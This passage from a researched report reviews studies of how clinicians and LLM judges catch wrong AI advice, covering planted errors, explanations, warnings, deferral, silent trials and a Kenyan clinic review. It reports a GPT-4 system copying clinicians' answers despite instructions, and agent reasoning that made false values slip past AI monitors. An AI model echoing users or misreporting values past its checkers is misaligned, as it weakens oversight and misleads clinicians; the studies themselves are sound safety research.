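Of the studies that planted errors in AI advice, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) had the most striking results. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the researchers had written but the radiologists believed came from a newly developed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

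| Radiologists' experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups performed almost identically. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, so in a trial without wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists using AI would have appeared to read as well as very experienced ones. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. On the study's scale of bias, they scored 4.0 for such errors, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In practice, these errors would lead to unnecessary tests.

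The differences in the table overstate how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because they compare wrong advice with right advice. Unaided radiologists would probably have scored below 80%, as they did in the mammography pilot. The accuracy figures of 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% may also understate how often radiologists detected wrong advice, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one counts as incorrect.

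In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) studied a real model's errors. Eight French pathologists diagnosed 115 slides of larynx biopsies once with the model's prediction and once without, at least two weeks apart. Each pathologist was randomly assigned to start with or without the prediction. The most dangerous error was missing an invasive carcinoma, a cancer that has begun to spread into the surrounding tissue.

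The pathologists read carcinoma slides 312 times with the model's help and missed the cancer 35 times. Their sensitivity without help was 82.7%, which implies about 54 misses, so the model prevented more misses than it caused. The model was also wrong in 19 of the 35 misses. In five of those 19, the pathologists had recognized the carcinoma when they worked without the model, so these five are correct-to-incorrect switches. The other 14 look like shared errors. The model may not have caused all five switches, since a pathologist who rereads a difficult slide weeks later might change the diagnosis without any AI.

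These results also give a rough estimate of detection. The eight pathologists made 48 readings of the six carcinomas the model missed and diagnosed the cancer in 29 of them, so they detected at least 60% of the model's misses. They overrode only about 6% of its correct carcinoma diagnoses, and d′ was about 1.8, far higher than in the mammography pilot. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests that detection depends heavily on how clearly the clinician can see the evidence against the advice. Evaluators therefore can't apply a detection rate from mammography to pathology.

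In one of the 19 readings, a head and neck specialist rejected the model's prediction of low-grade dysplasia, a mild precancerous change, and chose high-grade dysplasia. This diagnosis was also wrong, but it was closer to the truth and less likely to lead to a dangerous delay. Two less experienced pathologists accepted predictions of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue, even though the model had marked those predictions as low-confidence. A simple count of missed cancers would not show the difference between these readings.

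### A live test of thyroid ultrasound

In both of those studies, the readers received finished images. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) had participants make the images themselves. Twenty participants, from final-year medical students to senior trainees in ear, nose and throat surgery, each scanned the same five patients. They used S-Detect, software that labels a lump in the thyroid gland "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant". Participants had ten minutes per patient to scan and classify the lump, run the software and classify the lump again. The researchers worked out from each classification whether it called for a biopsy, and compared the result with the judgement of three experts.

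Participants changed their biopsy recommendation in 11 of 90 cases. Seven changes went from correct to incorrect and four from incorrect to correct. Students made seven of the 11 changes, and the most experienced group made one. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 69.8% before the AI to 69.3% after it. The seven-to-four split is weak evidence that the software did more harm than good, since 11 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

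The software made many errors in this trial without researchers planting any. One of the five patients had cancer, and the software labelled her nodule correctly in only 15% of scans. Its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on which participant held the probe. When researchers plant errors in finished images, every reader receives the same advice. In live scanning, the operator chooses the image that the software analyses, and an operator who chooses poorly may both receive wrong advice and be less able to recognize it.

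Some of the trial's correct-to-incorrect switches may also have followed right advice. The experts recommended biopsies for three patients whose nodules were benign, because they could not be sure of this from the ultrasound. "Possibly benign" was the right label for these nodules, but it could lead a participant to drop a biopsy that the experts recommended. Evaluators can report switches after right and wrong outputs in separate rows to distinguish these cases.

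This trial is as close as researchers have come to testing whether clinicians notice wrong AI advice during live ultrasound. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, no experiment has yet given them deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they scanned.

### Experiments with language models

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were unmodified for half of the physicians, who served as the control group, and contained deliberate errors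 in three of the six cases for the other half. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the researchers wanted the errors to be subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on their list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps. The mean score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones.

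The raw difference is 11.6 points, but the trial's main result is a difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), adjusted with a statistical model for other influences on the scores. Random assignment balances these influences on average, but with only 22 physicians in each group, one group may by chance contain stronger diagnosticians. The adjustment increased the difference, which suggests that the physicians with flawed advice would otherwise have scored slightly higher than the control group.

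Both figures understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because they average over six cases, only three of which had errors. If the other three cases were unaffected, the adjusted fall on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the fall on flawed cases was about 40 points among those who consulted it. This rough estimate is close to the 37-point difference for the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment.

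In the registration that MedPath copied, the diagnosis a physician considers most likely can earn 18 points, while most other items earn one point or less, so the main score mostly reflects whether the physician settled on the right diagnosis. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), another registration of the trial in the AEA RCT Registry, gives that diagnosis only two points. The result for the top diagnosis alone was similar to the main score, at 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. But neither score shows whether a physician who avoided the planted error had noticed it or had not read the recommendation.

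Language models also draft text for clinicians to edit, and a mistake can remain even if the clinician changes other parts of the draft. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. The failures were spread across all four drafts, with 13 to 15 physicians dealing inadequately with each error, according to epocrates.

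The physicians sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts without edits. In the remaining failures, they changed the draft but left the error in. A hospital that monitors how often clinicians edit AI drafts would count these edited drafts as reviewed, even though the patient would still get the wrong information. Surveys cannot replace testing either. In the same study, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

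The simulation does not show how many mistakes the physicians would have made if they had written the replies themselves. Without a draft, a tired doctor might also have left out the warnings missing from the two drafts with harmful omissions. Adding a group that answers the 18 messages without drafts would show how many of the failures the AI caused.

### Experience and training

Experience seems to help clinicians reject wrong advice, but only partly. Even the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI outputs more often than others do, and that clinicians defer more when an output is harder to check. Experience may therefore help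 partly by making outputs easier to check, since a specialist can quickly verify what a trainee would have to look up.

Some of the evidence for this effect is very limited. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians used real case records to judge whether children had autism. Each clinician reviewed two cases with an AI tool and two without it. The researchers included some cases that the tool had actually gotten wrong, and did not tell the participants. When the tool was wrong, trainees were correct 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 66.67%. The study's totals imply that these percentages rest on only ten decisions, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians. One different answer from a trainee would have changed 0% to 25%. Participants were highly confident both when the tool was right and when it was wrong, so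 a colleague could not have used their confidence to tell which diagnoses needed a second look.

The clinicians most vulnerable to wrong advice may also gain the most from correct advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions markedly reduced the improvement. A hospital that reserved such a tool for specialists would avoid some errors but lose most of the benefit. Hospitals should therefore test whether the staff who will use the tool notice wrong advice, and report the results by experience level.

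The trial by Qazi and colleagues shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent wrong advice from lowering physicians' scores. Every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show that it is useless; untrained physicians might have done worse. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomize physicians twice, first to training or none and then to flawed or error-free advice. They should also compare d′, a measure of how well physicians tell wrong advice from correct advice, between trained and untrained physicians, because training might only make them more willing to disagree.

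It is also unclear how much of the problem is specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Training that covers only how AI systems fail may not address a more general habit of accepting advice when the answer is uncertain.

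### How often the advice is wrong

In all these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than hospitals would accept from a product in routine use.

| Study | Advice each participant saw | Wrong advice | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 50 mammograms | 12 | 24% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, each session with AI | 90 chest X-rays | 12 | 13% |
| Qazi and colleagues, flawed-advice group | 6 written cases | 3 | 50% |
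| Biro and colleagues | 18 draft replies | 4 | 22% |

Researchers plant many errors because they need enough of them to analyse. To estimate a detection rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points, a study needs about 92 independent chances to detect an error. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, clinicians would have to review about 1,840 outputs to encounter that many errors.

A high error rate can shift the results in either direction. For example, participants who notice a few mistakes may become more alert and catch more errors than they would on a ward where the system had been right for weeks. Dratsch and colleagues started with ten correct suggestions, which built some trust before the errors began, but ten cases are a poor substitute for months of reliable use.

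Alternatively, participants who notice errors may stop trusting the system and reject correct advice as well. This would raise the false override rate and make the AI look less useful than it is. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a related effect. When a set of mammograms contains more cancers than usual, radiologists may unconsciously change how suspicious an image must look before they flag it. Experiments often use such sets, so their threshold may shift even if the AI makes no errors.

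The experiments may also make clinicians look worse at catching errors than they are. No patient suffers if a participant accepts a wrong suggestion, so some participants may check less carefully than they do at work. In the study of real electrocardiograms cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong readings. Physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues missed a far larger share of the flawed drafts. The tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to the setting, but the gap is a reason not to treat a simulated detection rate as a best or worst case for practice.

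The simulation of draft replies produced up to 80 chances to correct a flawed draft, but it contained only four different errors. Adding more physicians would give a more precise estimate for those four but would not show how they respond to other errors. To estimate a detection rate for a class of errors, such as wrong doses, an evaluator needs many different examples and can divide them among the participants so that nobody sees too many.

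None of the studies in the table varied the share of wrong advice, so they can't show whether frequent errors make clinicians more alert or merely less trusting. Researchers could test this directly by randomizing clinicians to systems that are wrong in, say, 2%, 10% or 30% of cases. All groups would see the same few wrong outputs late in the session, and researchers would compare detection on those outputs alone. The group with the lowest error rate would need either long sessions or many participants who each see only one or two errors.

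Clinicians in these experiments also give only one final answer per case, so the experiments can't measure how long a wrong decision stands before someone reverses it. Researchers could measure this by replaying a hospital admission in stages, with an error planted in the AI's advice, and recording the stage at which each clinician corrects it. Suppose the AI fails to recommend an urgent antibiotic, and four of ten clinicians correct the error at once, three the next day and three never. The detection rate is 70%, but if the patient needed the drug within three hours, only 40% of the clinicians corrected the error in time.

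## Making wrong AI advice easier to catch

Manufacturers and hospitals can help clinicians notice more of an AI system's errors by changing how and when its advice appears. They can test such a change with a planted-error study in which some clinicians use the new design and others use the old one. The study should report the time per case along with the detection rate and the false override rate, because a design that helps clinicians catch a few more errors may slow them down too much to be worth using.

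### Explanations

Developers often add explanations in the hope that clinicians will notice when the system's reasons are bad. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues that tested this on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants diagnosed real patients with respiratory failure from short case descriptions and chest X-rays. An AI model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model's rating.

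Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, about three or four times the gain from the accurate model. Heatmaps did not restore the lost accuracy, even though those for the age-based model highlighted bones instead of lungs.

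To catch the error from such a heatmap, a clinician has to realise that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia, guess that the model is using it as a sign of age, and conclude that the rating is worthless. A clinician who treats the colours as a rough guide won't reason this way. Heatmaps can also look right when the model is wrong, since a model may use the correct part of the lung but classify it wrongly.

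A different weakness of written explanations is that the language model that reached the wrong conclusion also writes the argument for it, and can include only the findings that support it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a 2026 experiment by Xu and colleagues. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Among lay people, the explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

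Xu suggests that an expert checks an explanation against what they already know, while for a novice the explanation becomes part of the evidence. That doesn't account for the Michigan trial, in which trained clinicians lost 11.3 points. The tasks may explain the difference. A doctor can look at a skin lesion and form an opinion, but the causes of respiratory failure are hard to tell apart, so the Michigan clinicians may have had a weaker opinion of their own to check the model's rating against.

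### Citations

A citation points the clinician to evidence outside the model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether physicians can use citations to tell good answers from bad ones. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering questions about skin disease. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

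Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 of the 736 decisions changing from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. How physicians responded to CORA's advice depended heavily on what they thought of the sources.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
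| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Checking the sources was worthwhile overall. On a subset of questions that three physicians each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The check also led physicians to miss good advice. When they were wrong and saw no support for CORA's correct answer, they failed to adopt it in 33 of 50 cases.

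These figures don't prove that the citations caused the deference. The physicians rated the sources after reading CORA's answer, and those it had already persuaded may have judged its sources generously. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions, and no group saw CORA's answers without sources. A stronger test would give every physician the same wrong answer and randomly attach a source that seems to support it, an irrelevant source or no source.

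### Warnings on individual answers

A warning tells the clinician which answers to check most carefully. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial published in June 2026, randomized 72 physicians with training in AI. All diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. This rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

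The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). An earlier trial with a similar design, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had found that flawed advice lowered scores by 14.0 points. These results are not enough to conclude that warnings recover about half of the loss, because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different comparisons, and the size of the warnings' effect is uncertain.

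The 7.6 points also combine the cases with flawed advice and those with sound advice, and the trial's abstract gives no separate results. With three cases of each kind, several combinations fit:

| Change on flawed cases | Change on sound cases | Average over the six cases | Average if 5% of advice is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 | −3.7 |
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |

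In the second row, the warnings make physicians doubt good advice. A hospital where 95% of the advice was sound would then score lower with the warnings than without them. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

Warnings can change how clinicians treat outputs that have no warning. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and without warnings, clinicians reject 30 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the right ones. Suppose a warning appears on 70% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, and clinicians check outputs less carefully when they don't see one.

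| Output | Warning | Number | Share that clinicians reject | Number rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Yes | 35 | 80% | 28 |
| Wrong | No | 15 | 40% | 6 |
| Right | Yes | 95 | 40% | 38 |
| Right | No | 855 | 6% | 51 |

Clinicians now catch 34 wrong outputs and override 89 right ones, both small improvements. If the warning appeared on only 40% of the wrong outputs and clinicians reacted to it in the same way, they would catch 28, fewer than without any warnings. On these assumptions, the warning has to appear on at least half of the errors to help. Evaluators should therefore report the four rows separately.

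### Whether the clinician or the AI answers first

In the experiment that Columbia DBMI describes, clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Among physicians, this effect was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a written explanation. This suggests that clinicians should commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

A randomized trial comparing the two orders seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggestions for next steps before answering. The other group answered using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could then revise.

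Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first opinion. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most in practice, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

However, the trial planted no errors, and the AI on its own scored 87% on average. When the advice is better than the physicians' own answers, following it more readily will raise their scores. The higher score may therefore reflect the same deference that Xu and colleagues observed, and physicians who see the AI first could score higher on average while accepting more of its errors. Everett and colleagues could count harmful changes only in the group that answered first, because the other group never recorded an unaided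 answer. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the physicians consulted the AI. Researchers would have to randomize the order and plant errors in the same trial to determine which order is safer.

Answering first took longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631, but the difference could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions increased the gap to 92 seconds. With that gap, a doctor who consulted the AI on 20 cases a day would spend about an extra half an hour.

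### When the AI copies the clinician

If the clinician answers first and the AI reads that answer, the AI can also become less useful as a check. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases, 29 from each group, for whether the AI's list of diagnoses included all three that a clinician had proposed. It did in 48% of cases when the AI answered second and 3% when it answered first. In the AI-first cases, the model had not seen a clinician's answer, so the researchers compared its list with answers from clinicians in the other group about the same patient. The 3% is therefore an estimate of how often the lists would match by coincidence. For next steps, the figures were 52% when the AI answered second and 24% when it answered first.

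The model did this despite an instruction to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. The preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) reproduces that instruction. The team checked for copying only after the session facilitator noticed it while reading the transcripts.

An AI can harmlessly repeat a clinician's diagnosis if the diagnosis is reasonable, and an AI list that includes it may still rank another diagnosis higher. But if the clinician is wrong, the AI may appear to confirm the mistake. A safer design is to send the case to the AI without the clinician's diagnosis, so the AI can't copy it, then store the AI's answer and show it after the clinician has committed to a diagnosis.

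Copying is harder to measure in free text, where a model may mention a clinician's idea to reject it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used a language model to grade each response. A proposed next step counted as copied only if a reasonable clinician would conclude that the AI was recommending it as part of its own plan.

### Letting the AI hand over uncertain cases

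An AI system can also abstain, giving no answer when it is uncertain, or defer, passing the case to a clinician. In 2023, Google researchers and their colleagues published CoDoC, a well-known deferral system. It learned from past cases at which levels of the AI's confidence clinicians had been more accurate than the AI, and it deferred new cases at those levels. In an earlier example described by Everett and colleagues, Wilder and colleagues (2020) trained a model to find breast cancer cells in lymph node slides. They trained it to be most accurate where pathologists were weakest and to learn when to defer to them.

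The invented figures below show how deferral can make the two together more accurate than either alone.

| AI's confidence | Cases | Errors if the AI decides | Errors if clinicians decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 14 | 35 |
| Medium | 200 | 20 | 16 |
| Low | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 64 | 66 |

If the AI decides the high-confidence cases and clinicians decide the rest, they make 45 errors in total (14 + 16 + 15). The clinicians still have to work through 300 cases, and nobody catches the AI's 14 confident errors. A hospital could ask clinicians to review the AI's 700 cases too, but knowing that the AI was confident might make them less likely to disagree with it.

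Deferral works only if the AI is less confident on the cases it gets wrong. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, found no sign of this in the answers of seven current systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5. They gave each system 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic X-rays, chosen because each contained a trap. The systems failed 79% of the time, and when they failed, they never expressed uncertainty, asked for a better image or declined to answer. The researchers didn't ask for confidence ratings, so the result shows only that the systems did not express uncertainty unprompted.

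A developer can use other signals to decide when a system should abstain. CORA, for example, repeats its search up to three times until it rates the evidence as sufficient. Chanda and colleagues report that it did rate the evidence as sufficient on only 2,207 of 4,855 benchmark questions, so a version that abstained on the rest would hand back more than half. Evaluators should report both the share of cases handed back at each possible cut-off and the error rate among the cases the AI keeps. Otherwise a developer could get a very low error rate by having the system answer only the easiest questions.

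### A second AI as checker

A hospital can have a second language model, called a judge, check the first model's work before it reaches a clinician or takes effect. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six openly available judges on planted errors. The judges reviewed the work of an agent, an AI program that takes actions itself. This agent looked up results and ordered drugs and tests in a simulated patient record. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. The judges assessed every run separately.

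Each judge's score was its detection rate minus its false alarm rate, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell faulty runs from correct ones and 1 for a perfect judge. Judges that saw only the task and the agent's final answer scored about 0 and flagged 56% of the correct runs as unsafe. Many of the errors, such as skipping a blood test before ordering a drug, left the final answer unchanged. When the judges also saw the agent's actions and the data the record returned, the false alarm rate fell to 7%. The returned data alone improved the score by 0.39.

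Adding the agent's written reasoning did not help overall. It lowered the score by 0.18 for clinical values that the agent had misreported, possibly because the reasoning made the false values look well founded. If so, persuasive explanations can mislead AI judges much as they can mislead clinicians.

The judges caught some types of error more often than others. The table also includes a conventional program that applied fixed rules to the record, such as requiring the right laboratory check before an order.

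| Planted error | Average judge | Majority of the six judges | Rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Order that contradicts a laboratory result | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Clinical value misreported | 49% | 35% | 70% |
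| Order reported as placed but never placed | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All errors | 84% | 87% | 71% |

The judges had the most trouble with misreported values. Of 40 reviewed verdicts that passed a run as safe, nine had explanations stating that the reported value contradicted the record. A clearer instruction might get judges to raise the alarm when they find such an error. Medical training didn't make a judge more reliable. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, failed to flag four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general model of the same size flagged all nine.

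Skipped checks were easier to find than the earlier evidence on omissions suggests. The judges had a complete list of the agent's actions and a short, well-defined task, so a missing step was noticeable. Ghafouri cites another study in which judges of AI-written clinical notes detected additions and alterations but were close to chance on omissions.

As with sepsis alerts, most warnings are false when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs contained an error, and 63% if 5% did. The study used one simulated record system, short tasks and a single error per run, and did not include the leading commercial models.

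### When several models make the same mistake

Adding more judges helps less than their individual detection rates suggest. If six judges each caught 84% of errors independently, a majority of at least four would catch about 94%. The actual majority caught 87%. Ghafouri found that combining the judges raised the score from 0.81 for the best single judge to only about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors. For misreported values, a majority vote did worse than the average judge (35% compared with 49%), as it will whenever most judges miss an error.

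The ClinEdge results show that widely used commercial systems also tend to fail on the same cases. All seven systems failed the same 11 of the 32 cases. Some overlap would happen by chance because the cases were so hard. If each system independently failed 79% of cases, all seven would fail the same six or so. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, compared with the 66.8% that Sharma and colleagues expected by chance. These figures alone show only moderate clustering.

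The wrong answers themselves are stronger evidence that different systems make the same mistakes. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems picked the same wrong option. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. A warning that relies on disagreement between systems can't catch errors like these, because the systems agree.

ClinEdge can't show how common such errors are in ordinary practice. The researchers chose difficult cases, recorded one answer per system and had no doctors attempt the same cases. They may also sell evaluations on the unpublished cases, though they report no ties to the companies whose systems they tested.

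Combining several models into a warning system helps much less when the models miss the same errors. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors, and each of three checking models misses 20 of them. If their misses were independent, fewer than one error would get past all three on average. But if every model misses the same 15 errors because they learned from similar data, adding the second and third checkers only reduces the number of missed errors from 20 to about 15. For those 15, the clinician also sees a signal that the advice passed the checks, which may be more persuasive than no signal at all.

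The traffic light in the June 2026 trial averaged the ratings of three models, so it has this limitation. The trial did not test for it because the researchers planted the errors, and a language model may easily detect a mistake that it would not have made. The errors a system makes on its own are more likely to be ones that other models also make, so the 7.6-point benefit could be smaller in practice. A hospital considering such a warning should first run it on a sample of its AI system's real errors and count how many get a green light.

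Combining checkers that work in different ways also helps. In Ghafouri's study, the rule-based program missed every wrong code, while the judges caught nearly all of them. The program caught twice as many misreported values as the majority of the judges. Together, the program and the majority caught 97% of the errors. Their combined false alarm rate is less certain, because only runs that passed the program's rules could count as correct, so the program could not raise a false alarm on those runs. When applied to 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark had accepted, the program flagged nine (1.5%). In all nine, the agent had correctly decided that the patient needed no order but had not looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

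## Following errors through live clinical use

Evaluators can find a system's errors by testing it on past records, and they can plant errors in an experiment to see how clinicians respond to wrong advice. Neither method measures how many errors reach patients in a working clinic, where staff are busy, patients differ from those in the test records and the software changes. To find out, evaluators introduce the system in stages, each of which can answer different questions. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of systems that help choose heart-rhythm drugs, recommends a silent trial, then early use with clinicians, a randomized trial and continuing surveillance.

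| Stage | Timing of errors | Whether clinicians catch them | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | When each wrong output would have appeared | Nothing | What the error could have caused |
| Limited live use with record review | When the output appeared and the notes changed | Whether wrong advice reached the final notes | Individual cases, with no comparison group |
| Randomized trial | Whether patients get treatment sooner | Only if reviewers also examine the outputs | Differences in fairly common outcomes |
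| Continuing surveillance | How long errors last before someone finds them | Only for errors that staff report or reviewers sample | Rare harms and changes over time |

### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, the AI runs on live patients, but the people treating them don't see its output. The basic procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the version of the model and the threshold for an alert.
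2. Run the system on every eligible patient, and log when each input arrived and when the output would have appeared.
3. Hide the output from the treating clinicians, and agree beforehand what to do if it reveals an immediate danger.
4. Ask clinicians who have not seen the output to establish the reference standard.
5. Record what the treating clinicians decided, and when.

The second step can reveal problems that don't appear in past records. For example, a laboratory result may be recorded under the time the blood was drawn, even though it reached the system an hour later. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* notes that silent trials test whether inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical.

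A silent trial can also stop a failing model before clinicians rely on it. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, when the researchers ran it silently on new patients. They found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the format of the images had shifted. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two silent-trial datasets.

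Because the clinicians work without the AI, a silent trial also reveals shared errors, the cases that both get wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the clinicians are also wrong in 15 of those. After launch, the 15 shared errors will probably remain. How many of the other 35 get through depends on how often clinicians keep to their own judgement when the AI contradicts it. The evaluator can therefore expect between 15 and 50 of the AI's errors to get through, but a silent trial can't narrow that range.

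*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in the UK's National Health Service, meaning that radiologists could not see the AI's results. This removed the risk of automation bias during the trial, but it also meant the trial could not measure that bias. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly notes that a silent trial cannot directly show the AI's effect on workload or reporting times.

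Many silent trials don't even establish how often the system is wrong on site. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC and PPV, but far fewer described checking the outputs against the patients' actual clinical condition. The review found no formal guidelines for running silent trials. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international project is now writing some, and the project's leader wants silent trials to become mandatory.

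### A record review in Kenyan clinics

Once clinicians can see the AI's response, reviewers can check what the clinicians did with it. The method requires three saved texts for each visit: the clinician's notes before using the AI, the AI's response and the final notes. Reviewers look for risks to the patient in each text, then compare the three.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) applied this method in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private company in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with less training than a doctor who can diagnose and prescribe independently. A tool called AI Consult let the officer click a button in the electronic record to send the visit's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and get advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment. Clinicians used it in 36,670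 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. Kenyan doctors reviewed a random sample of 1,469 visits in which the clinician had asked for the most detailed kind of advice.

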